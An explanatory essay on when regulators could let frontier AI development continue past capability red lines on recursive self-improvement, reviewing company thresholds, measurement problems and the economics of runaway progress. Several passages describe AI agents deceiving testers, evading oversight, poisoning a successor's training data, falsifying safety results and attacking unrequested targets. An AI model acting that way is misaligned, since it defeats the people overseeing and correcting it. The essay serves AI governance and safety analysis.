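# When should regulators let AI development continue past a capability red line?

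## What is a capability red line, and what must be decided once it is crossed?

A capability red line is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer must stop developing or deploying a model until it meets set conditions. Red lines apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Enforcing a red line requires a regulator, meaning any public body with legal power to permit, delay or forbid a model's training or deployment. However, developers have set most existing red lines themselves, in voluntary policies.

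People use "red line" for three kinds of limit. Some limit how people use AI, such as a ban on letting a machine make nuclear launch decisions. Some limit what an AI system does, such as a rule that no system may break into computers on its own. A capability red line limits what a model *can* do, even if it has never done it. Published lists tend not to separate the last two. The World Economic Forum (2025) divides red lines into harmful uses by people and harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems, with no separate category for capability. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, explains "behaviors" as what AI systems can do.

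A system crosses a behaviour line only by doing something, and by then the harm may already have happened, whereas a model can cross a capability line without having done anything wrong. The regulator must therefore act on test results and forecasts, and the developer can fairly ask what it would take to be allowed to continue. Some people answer that nothing should be enough, but anyone who rejects a permanent ban should tell the developer what condition it would have to meet.

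### The dangers behind the line

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. People can stay involved to varying degrees. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants the law to prevent the "full" version, in which AI systems rework their own code, design and training and build their successors with no human involvement, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If each generation takes less time to build than the one before, the result could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up so sharply that people can't oversee it.

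*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this might happen. AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) might find better algorithms, which would make them better at finding algorithms. Or the learning method might stay fixed while a model trains on data it generates and so gets better at generating training data. Clymer and colleagues call both routes speculative and accept that rapid, cheap improvement may never arrive. They define the dangerous case as agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or to kill tens of millions of people.

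Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. A takeover is loss of control in which AI systems gain decisive power over human institutions. These are working definitions, as the literature has no agreed ones. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions of loss of control and found that they disagree even on whether people could regain control. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves open the possibility of recovery, while several scientific reports describe a state with no clear way back. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: deviation, which does some harm and is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control,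 which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A regulator has to say which degree it means, because a developer that promises only that its model will not cause strict loss of control has promised far less than one that also rules out the bounded kind.

Runaway progress could lead to loss of control as agents take over more of a company's research and fewer people understand how the company built its newest model. Clymer and colleagues point out that a poorly aligned agent, meaning one that doesn't reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, could plant material in its successor's training data, falsify the result of a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour in a model it is grading. Speed makes these problems worse because safety methods and government responses lag behind AI development. But a single model could also escape control without runaway progress,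 and very fast progress could in principle stay governable if oversight sped up with it.

What would a model have to be able to do? Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that grew out of a mandate from world leaders, list seven abilities relevant to loss of control and warn that the list is incomplete:

- **Agentic capabilities:** making and carrying out plans, delegating work and using tools in pursuit of long-term goals, in spite of obstacles.
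- **Deception:** systematically producing false beliefs in others, including about the system's own aims and actions.
- **Theory of mind:** inferring and predicting what people believe, want and are likely to conclude.
- **Situational awareness:** using information about itself, about how people can modify it and about where it is running, including whether it is in a test.
- **Oversight evasion:** getting round monitoring or switching it off.
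- **Persuasion:** convincing people to believe or do things.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** making and maintaining copies or variants of itself.

No single one of these abilities shows that a model is dangerous, and a good assistant needs several of them. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control also requires that the model have a propensity to use its abilities against human control, and that people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about which combination of abilities, at what level, would be enough. Some think that AI systems will never acquire such a combination, or that monitoring would catch the dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed the abilities only in rudimentary form and in laboratory settings, and did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. They made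 that judgement before the events of the following summer, and a regulator would be unwise to rely on it now.

### Four points at which permission can be given

A regulator can say yes or no at four points in a model's life cycle, with different evidence to consider at each.

Before training, the regulator has no new model to test. It can examine the developer's plans, its security, the computing power it intends to use and the behaviour of its previous model, but must forecast the rest. Refusing permission at this stage is safest, because there is not yet a new model that could escape or be stolen, but the decision is also based on the least evidence.

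During training, the developer can test partly trained versions of the model and halt the run if an ability appears earlier than expected. But in the later phases of training, current models already run code and use tools in practice environments, so some of the danger begins before training ends.

The next moment comes before internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model, including for research on the model's successors. By then the model is complete, testers can examine it properly, and no customer depends on it yet.

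Public release comes last, and governments have mostly checked models at this stage. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the American and British state institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to track what companies were running internally.

For some dangers, release is a sensible point for regulators to intervene, because a criminal who wants help from a model generally needs access to it, and release provides that access. Recursive self-improvement depends instead on the developer's own use of the model, and a company could run a great many copies of an unreleased model on AI research for months. Loss of control is also a risk before release. Bengio and colleagues name access and permissions among the features of a deployment that raise the risk, and an agent doing research inside an AI company may have a good deal of both, including access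 to computing power, training code and perhaps the files that make up the model itself. If a regulator only refused release, the model would still be at work in the place where it could do the most to shape its successor.

Amodei's outline for legislation, as Mynavi News summarises it, would require developers of frontier models to assess risks when they start training a new model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society were unacceptable. Controls on internal use could restrict much of a company's research, including the work of safety researchers, who also want to use the newest model.

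### Lines without conditions

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter that became the best-known early demand for a stop. They asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The letter set the line at a named model and fixed a minimum pause that no test result could shorten.

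Later that year developers began to publish "if-then" policies, which require a developer to have stated safeguards in place, or hold back, if a model reaches a stated ability. Such policies were common practice by the end of 2025, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one that year. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's rule for models above a critical level of cyberattack ability, which is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. The rule set the stopping point but left the standard for starting again to be written later. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies pledged to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", a pledge that depends on what counts as adequate.

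Scientists proposed the red line that bears most directly on an intelligence explosion. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories of the resulting statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five lines, which concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive their designers and regulators about any of this. The signatories wanted people to explicitly approve, and take part in, any step by which a system copies or improves itself, including the creation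 of new systems of similar or greater ability. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who should show through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that they will not cross the lines.

This line is conditional, because approval lifts it, but it leaves open who must approve and on what grounds. A manager who clicks "yes" on a training run that AI agents designed has, in some sense, given explicit human approval. A year later, Clymer and colleagues, several of them from organisations close to the dialogues, wrote that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear".

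The same group of scientists came nearest to an answer in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, set below the red lines. Once a model passes one, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before any further training or deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting. The statement calls for "high confidence" and an analysis that would convince the scientific community, but it doesn't specify how low the risk must be.

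The 2025 *Global Call*, launched at the United Nations General Assembly that September, urges governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It now has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Fast Company South Africa (2025) reported that the campaign wanted proof in advance, through technical testing and independent verification, rather than reliance on liability after harm. The organisers define a red line more strictly than the scientists did, as a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Their own example doesn't quite fit this definition, since it forbids systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human *authorization*, which makes the prohibition depend on a circumstance. For a future treaty, they want a list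 of prohibitions, a means of verification and an independent body to oversee it, but they don't include a procedure for lifting a prohibition.

There is a decent reason for this imbalance. People who disagree about what would make a powerful AI system safe can often still agree on what would be alarming. The campaign's organisers present red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree, and leave the exact definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. That seems right as a way to start a negotiation, but it gives a regulator very little guidance once a developer reports that its model has crossed a red line.

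### The two findings a regulator needs

This gap became a practical problem in 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei runs one of the competing companies, so his account is not neutral, though it is not an obvious sales pitch either. The same month, heads of state issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded to it for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Companies delayed or paused some of their own training. By November, Amodei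 (2026) was proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he still called a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Nautilus noted that autumn that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. If either government changes its mind, its officials will need a rule for deciding when development may continue, as well as the power to stop it.

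A rule that lets a developer continue past a red line has to rest on findings that progress will not then accelerate beyond control and that the model itself will not take control.

The two findings require different evidence. The finding about progress concerns a whole research operation: how much of the work AI systems do, how much they speed it up, what still holds it back, and whether people could stop it if they had to. Testing a single model cannot settle these questions. The finding about the model concerns one system in one setting, and it can be organized around the three ingredients that Bengio and colleagues describe. A developer might argue that its model lacks the necessary abilities, has them but no propensity to misuse them, or has no opportunity to misuse them where it is running.

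A developer could establish either finding and fail to establish the other. A model that does exactly what its developers intend might still speed up research so much that they no longer understand what they are building, and the trouble would then come from a model two or three generations later. A company whose progress is slow and entirely human-led might still train a model that deceives its testers.

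The two also depend on each other. Evidence that a model is safe is only about that model, so the faster a developer trains new models, the sooner the evidence is out of date. A developer's account of its own pace, in turn, is only as reliable as the systems that helped compile it, which may include the model under review. So a regulator can't approve a model once and for every purpose. Permission to answer customers' questions is separate from permission to help design the next model, and the evidence that justifies the first may be far from enough for the second.

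## How would a regulator know that the line has been crossed?

Companies and researchers have published several definitions of the red line for AI that improves AI. Some are based on which research tasks AI can do by itself, and others on how much faster a company improves its models than it used to. A test of ability can give a warning before anyone has used the model to develop its successor, unless the model hides what it can do. Faster improvement is more direct evidence of the danger, but confirming it takes months, and by then the faster research has already happened.

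### The published lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on severe risks, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it improves on the 2024 work of OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI would recognise this by either an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or AI progress that stays five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. At that speed, an advance like the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's older models, would take about four weeks.

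When a model reaches High, the only safeguard OpenAI specifically requires is stronger security. When one reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. High therefore works as an advance warning, whereas the superhuman agent would arrive at about the same time as the danger, and the fivefold speed-up would show only after it had begun. OpenAI makes these judgements itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

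These definitions date from April 2025 and may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. But on 1 September OpenAI still judged its new model, Astra, by the 2025 conditions for Critical cyberattack ability, so the 2025 levels for self-improvement were probably still in force too.

A regulator in California or the European Union would also receive OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties there. It sorts the risk of loss of control into three tiers, according to how well a model works on its own and how well it can deceive people and evade monitoring. In the top tier, the model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping control. None of the tiers mentions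 the pace of research. But the framework says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, a practice that a regulator could borrow.

Anthropic draws its line at a sustained twofold acceleration that is attributable to AI. This is also a measure of pace that the company takes itself, and it can confirm the acceleration only after it has begun. An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, contrasts Anthropic's twofold line with OpenAI's fivefold one. If "several months" means six, research at five times the normal speed would produce two and a half years' worth of progress (the critic rounds this up to about three) before OpenAI has to stop. The critic also expects the acceleration to rise quickly from fivefold to tenfold or twentyfold.

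In Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note he presents as rough, Tom Davidson puts the danger line at a threefold speed-up in software progress, but asks companies to pause at twofold unless they have adopted strong protective measures. Software progress includes reductions in the computing power a company needs to train a model of a given ability. Suppose a company used to halve this requirement every 12 months. At threefold speed, it would halve it three times in a year, an eightfold reduction. At twofold speed, the same reduction would take 18 months.

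Davidson wants companies to measure this every two months. They would pause if they had made three years' worth of progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2023, in 18 months or less and AI was plausibly the cause. The long window makes a lucky streak less likely to trigger a pause. But it also lets three years' worth of progress build up before the company stops, slightly more than OpenAI's rule would allow on the six-month reading. The advantage of Davidson's rule is that the company is still moving fairly slowly when it has to decide. He also offers a quicker version, triggered by one year's worth of progress in six months, for cases where AI is very likely the cause.

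If the acceleration came suddenly, a company could go from twofold to threefold before it had finished measuring. Davidson therefore adds a test of what the model can do. A company might choose ten research tasks such that a model unable to do five of them unaided almost certainly couldn't triple the pace. If a model passes, the company pauses. If the company doubts the result, it can give a few employees access and run a randomised trial to measure how much the model increases their productivity. If it then decides to continue, it would review the decision every month for six months and set a new test that could trigger another pause.

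What makes a line worth drawing in the first place? Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls such lines "tripwires" and proposes five criteria:

- There is a plausible account of how a model with this ability would endanger society.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could be difficult. If it were quick and cheap, nobody would need to commit to it in advance.
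- Without those precautions, the damage could be very great. Karnofsky looks for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
- The description can guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice.
- The ability might appear fairly soon.

Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research is crossed when AI either can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar total cost, or dramatically accelerates progress, by any mechanism, compared with 2022 to 2024. Only the first condition could give a warning before the company puts the AI to work. Karnofsky leaves the exact numbers to whoever adopts the tripwire, and he sets enforcement aside. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

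His fourth criterion is a useful check on OpenAI's Critical level, which seems to satisfy the other four. The framework describes that sign only as a "superhuman research-scientist agent," as the online critique points out, and gives no benchmark or method for identifying one. Two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether the same model qualified. In such cases, Karnofsky suggests that once a model passes the hardest test anyone can practicably run, people should arguably act as though it has the dangerous ability. It may still lack that ability, but they have no further way to check.

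### Which lines had AI crossed by September 2026?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published figures for its R&D Automation Index. Its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic had already reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic has not reported a sustained twofold acceleration.

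OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents now do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do.

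All of these figures come from the companies themselves, which have a motive to exaggerate them to investors and understate them to regulators. It is therefore hard to guess whether any errors make the figures too high or too low. If we take them at face value, they give the following results.

| Line | Evidence from August and September 2026 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Three days of agent work per researcher day; the research intern | Very probably |
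| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman research agent | The intern does tasks of a few days under human direction | No |
| OpenAI, Critical: fivefold speed-up for several months | OpenAI has reported nothing close to it | No |
| Anthropic: sustained twofold speed-up due to AI | Anthropic has reported none | No, on its own account |
| Davidson: three years' progress in 18 months | Neither company's figures measure this | Unknown |
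| Davidson: AI does many research tasks unaided | The intern; Claude leading 26% of the work | Probably |
| Karnofsky: AI does all of a top team's work | Claude leads about a quarter of it | No |
| Karnofsky: dramatic acceleration | Depends on the number chosen | Undecided |

AI could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace of research. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed. The whole job would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. On the same assumption, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, two-thirds to triple it, and four-fifths to multiply it by five. Davidson estimates that a threefold speed-up would probably require AI to automate more than 75% of research tasks. This calculation is crude, since AI can also help people with the remaining work or take on projects that nobody would otherwise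 have had time for. Still, the 80% figure for code is less dramatic than it looks, because writing code is only part of research and the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much of researchers' time it saves.

The verdict that OpenAI's models haven't reached Critical is fairly secure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is better evidence than OpenAI's public denial. The company wrote in September that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But Critical is a capability threshold, and a company could have a model able to run its research and still choose to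 keep people in charge.

That finding also makes it less clear than the table suggests whether the models passed Davidson's test of ability, because the result depends on how much help a model can receive and still count as working unaided. If they did pass, his line is the only one on the list that would clearly have required a pause in September, though a company that already had his protective measures in place could have continued. OpenAI has very probably crossed High, but that line requires only better security.

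The answer also depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI counts a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule that out. If a regulator did the same with Davidson's measure of pace, it would treat the line as crossed when the pace was unknown, and the company would have to produce its measurements to show otherwise. The regulator could therefore stop a company that it would have let continue, on the same number, if the burden were reversed.

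### Why one number doesn't settle it

A regulator would probably like a single figure from an independent body, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to supplying one. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR put this at about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

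To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model mostly fails. Few of its existing tasks are still that hard for the best models, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A result of "at least 16 hours" could therefore mean 20 hours or 100. METR could write longer tasks, but a skilled person would have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish its length, and models would keep improving in the meantime.

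The most concrete proposal in the online critique of OpenAI is to halt when METR's horizon passes two months. The critic chose two months because a good researcher needs about that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference would accept. Two months of full-time work is roughly 330 hours, about twenty times the longest horizon that METR can measure reliably. The critic's general principle, that the threshold should be a number fixed in advance and checked by an independent body, still seems right, but nobody currently has a test that can measure a horizon that long.

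A regulator could instead watch how fast the horizon grows, but faster growth can have several causes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. This doesn't show that AI companies had crossed Anthropic's line, because they bought far more computing power and changed their training methods over the same period, and the trend can't separate the effects of those changes from AI's own contribution.

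Software progress is no easier to measure from outside. The critic cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the first stage of training. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. The critic uses this uncertainty to argue against OpenAI's fivefold threshold, but it is a bigger problem for the twofold thresholds of Anthropic and Davidson, because smaller changes are harder to distinguish from measurement error. Lower thresholds give earlier warning but more false alarms. Developers have much better data on their own training runs, so a regulator using a twofold threshold will need to see those data.

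OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposes a different measure: a series of capability thresholds based on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. To go past the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor the model. The proposal builds on an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

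Unlike time horizons, perplexity doesn't require testers to find people to complete ever longer tasks. But Pachocki accepts that companies' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published its own values as a first step, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity is also only an indirect measure of the danger at issue, because two companies with equally capable models could differ widely in how much of their research they had handed over to AI.

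### What researchers think of fixed lines

This tension between precision and relevance came up repeatedly when Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, but almost all of them favoured measures to make progress more visible, such as mandatory reporting.

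A forecasting researcher argues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A regulator can easily check a benchmark score, but a company might reach the score without causing an explosion, or cause one without reaching the score. A phrase like "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger much better, but there is no agreed way to test for it. OpenAI's Critical level and the two-month horizon are examples of the two extremes.

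Some interviewees also objected to red lines on grounds of timing. A researcher at a frontier company thought that AI might reach a fixed threshold without anything important happening, in which case a ban would have held back useful work for nothing. A former company researcher gave what is probably the best short case for red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will sometimes stop the wrong project, but it is harder for a company with billions of dollars at stake to talk its way around.

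The study is better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not sample at random, and used Claude to help sort the participants' positions into categories. The interviews took place a year before the 2026 figures, when full automation was a more distant prospect. The study still bears directly on detection, because 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Mandatory reporting would help, but a regulator would still need some way to check the reports.

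### Who checks the company's figures?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. SecureBio, a non-profit, and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated biological risks. CAISI, the British AI Security Institute and a company called Irregular evaluated cyberattack risks. The paper argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the line, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in continuing development.

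OpenAI's later statements answer this only in part. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called for shared international measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and for rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. The company added that it did not intend these standards to be used for licensing or approving models. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that Pachocki went further, writing that voluntary frameworks might have to become mandatory standards, perhaps with third-party auditors, governments or international bodies involved. Yet OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, still leaves review and oversight of the company's risk decisions to its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee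 of its foundation's board.

Claims about pace are harder for outsiders to check than claims about weapons or cyberattacks. An outside tester can learn a good deal about those dangers from access to the model alone, but to check pace the tester would need the company's records of how its training efficiency has changed, what its researchers spend their time on, and how much computing power its agents use. That would probably take an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to the company's systems and staff. Amodei has proposed placing such evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman and Elon Musk have publicly backed him, but InfoCom reported in September that there was still no consensus on the basic standards for independent evaluation.

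## Could AI that improves AI accelerate beyond control, and would a waiting period prevent it?

A company that has doubled the pace of its AI research might keep accelerating or stay at the new speed, depending on which of two effects is stronger. Progress slows because improvements in AI software tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. But each improvement also speeds progress up by letting the same chips do more research. If the second effect is stronger, research accelerates even when nobody adds staff or computing power. Economists can express this condition as a threshold for a single number, and a regulator could ask developers for the data needed to estimate it. Some current estimates are above the threshold and others are below it.

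### The condition for runaway progress

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and cumulative effort is all the research to date. If r is 1 and a field has put in 1,000 researcher-years, doubling efficiency takes another 1,000, and doubling it again takes 2,000 more. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency requires four times the cumulative effort, so the first takes another 3,000 researcher-years and the second another 12,000.

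Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Once efficiency has doubled, those chips do twice as much research in a month, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. This factor is below 1 if r is above 1, so the doublings speed up, whereas they slow down if r is below 1.

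With r at 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research from twice the workforce, so it takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. With r at 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes about 1.35 times as long. Here are both cases with a first doubling of four months:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 3.6 months | 5.4 months |
| Third doubling | 3.2 months | 7.2 months |
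| Fourth doubling | 2.8 months | 9.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.5 months | 13.1 months |
| Gain in efficiency after one year | 11 times | 5 times |
| Gain in efficiency after two years | about 590 times | 14 times |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, 4 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 37 months. The formula implies infinitely many doublings in that time. No real system could do this, so the formula must fail before month 37, but we can't work out when from the formula alone.

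In the second case, efficiency still rises fivefold in the first year, even though progress slows throughout. Overseers who could cope with a doubling every year or two might lose control during that year, even without an explosion. A developer that proved r was below 1 would have shown that progress must eventually slow, but would still have to show that people could keep up in the meantime.

The formula also assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true anywhere. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cite a simple forecast by METR in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Until then, the tasks left to people will limit the speed-up. If those tasks make up a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times faster.

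Computing power could be a tighter constraint. AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. If a company doubled its number of AI researchers without adding chips, many of them might be left waiting for results.

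Efficiency also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already use 50% of the chip's capacity, their efficiency can at most double. A limit in one part of the process can also hold back the whole. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs to almost zero. The total falls by only about half, and improving that stage further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think it likely that AI progress will come in "growth spurts", which stall until AI starts to improve the stage that limits progress.

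The formula also omits something that would speed up progress. It holds the number of chips fixed, but better models bring in revenue and investment, which buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. That growth could keep progress fast even with r below 1, although a company can't build data centres as quickly as it can copy software.

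### How large is r?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works if both rates have been roughly constant. They take efficiency to have tripled each year, and they assume that research effort, which combines staff and computing power, has done the same. The two rates are therefore equal, and their estimate of r is 1, exactly at the threshold.

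Small changes in these inputs change the answer a lot. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast training efficiency has grown. One is 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scales, and another is tenfold a year for all stages combined. If research effort has tripled each year, r is about 0.8 by the first estimate and 2.1 by the second. Progress gradually slows if r is 0.8, but if r is 2.1 and the first doubling takes four months, the formula reaches infinity in about 13 months.

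*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and the ranges also run from below 1 to above it. Ho and Whitfill conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is at least hard to rule out, but warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are very poor.

A deeper problem with estimating r from the past is that some algorithmic improvements pay off only in larger training runs, and companies have been enlarging their training runs the whole time. Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence for this as conclusive. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once computing power stopped growing, so an estimate of r from years when it was growing would be much too high for fixed hardware. This is probably the best technical argument against an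 explosion driven by software alone. It would weaken if AI systems proved better than human researchers at finding improvements that work at small scale.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

While people still do part of the research, runaway progress requires better models to raise research productivity by enough, even if r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure model capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time software efficiency grows 2.7-fold. With r at 1, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5). For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold it would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

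To see whether models do this, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period, but by April 2026 Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, a little over half of what the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true feedback weaker still. They conclude that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback seemed to be strengthening.

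That conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. The calculation also averages over two years, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that the benefit of each extra point was probably rising during that time. They call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and a regulator shouldn't give it more weight than that.

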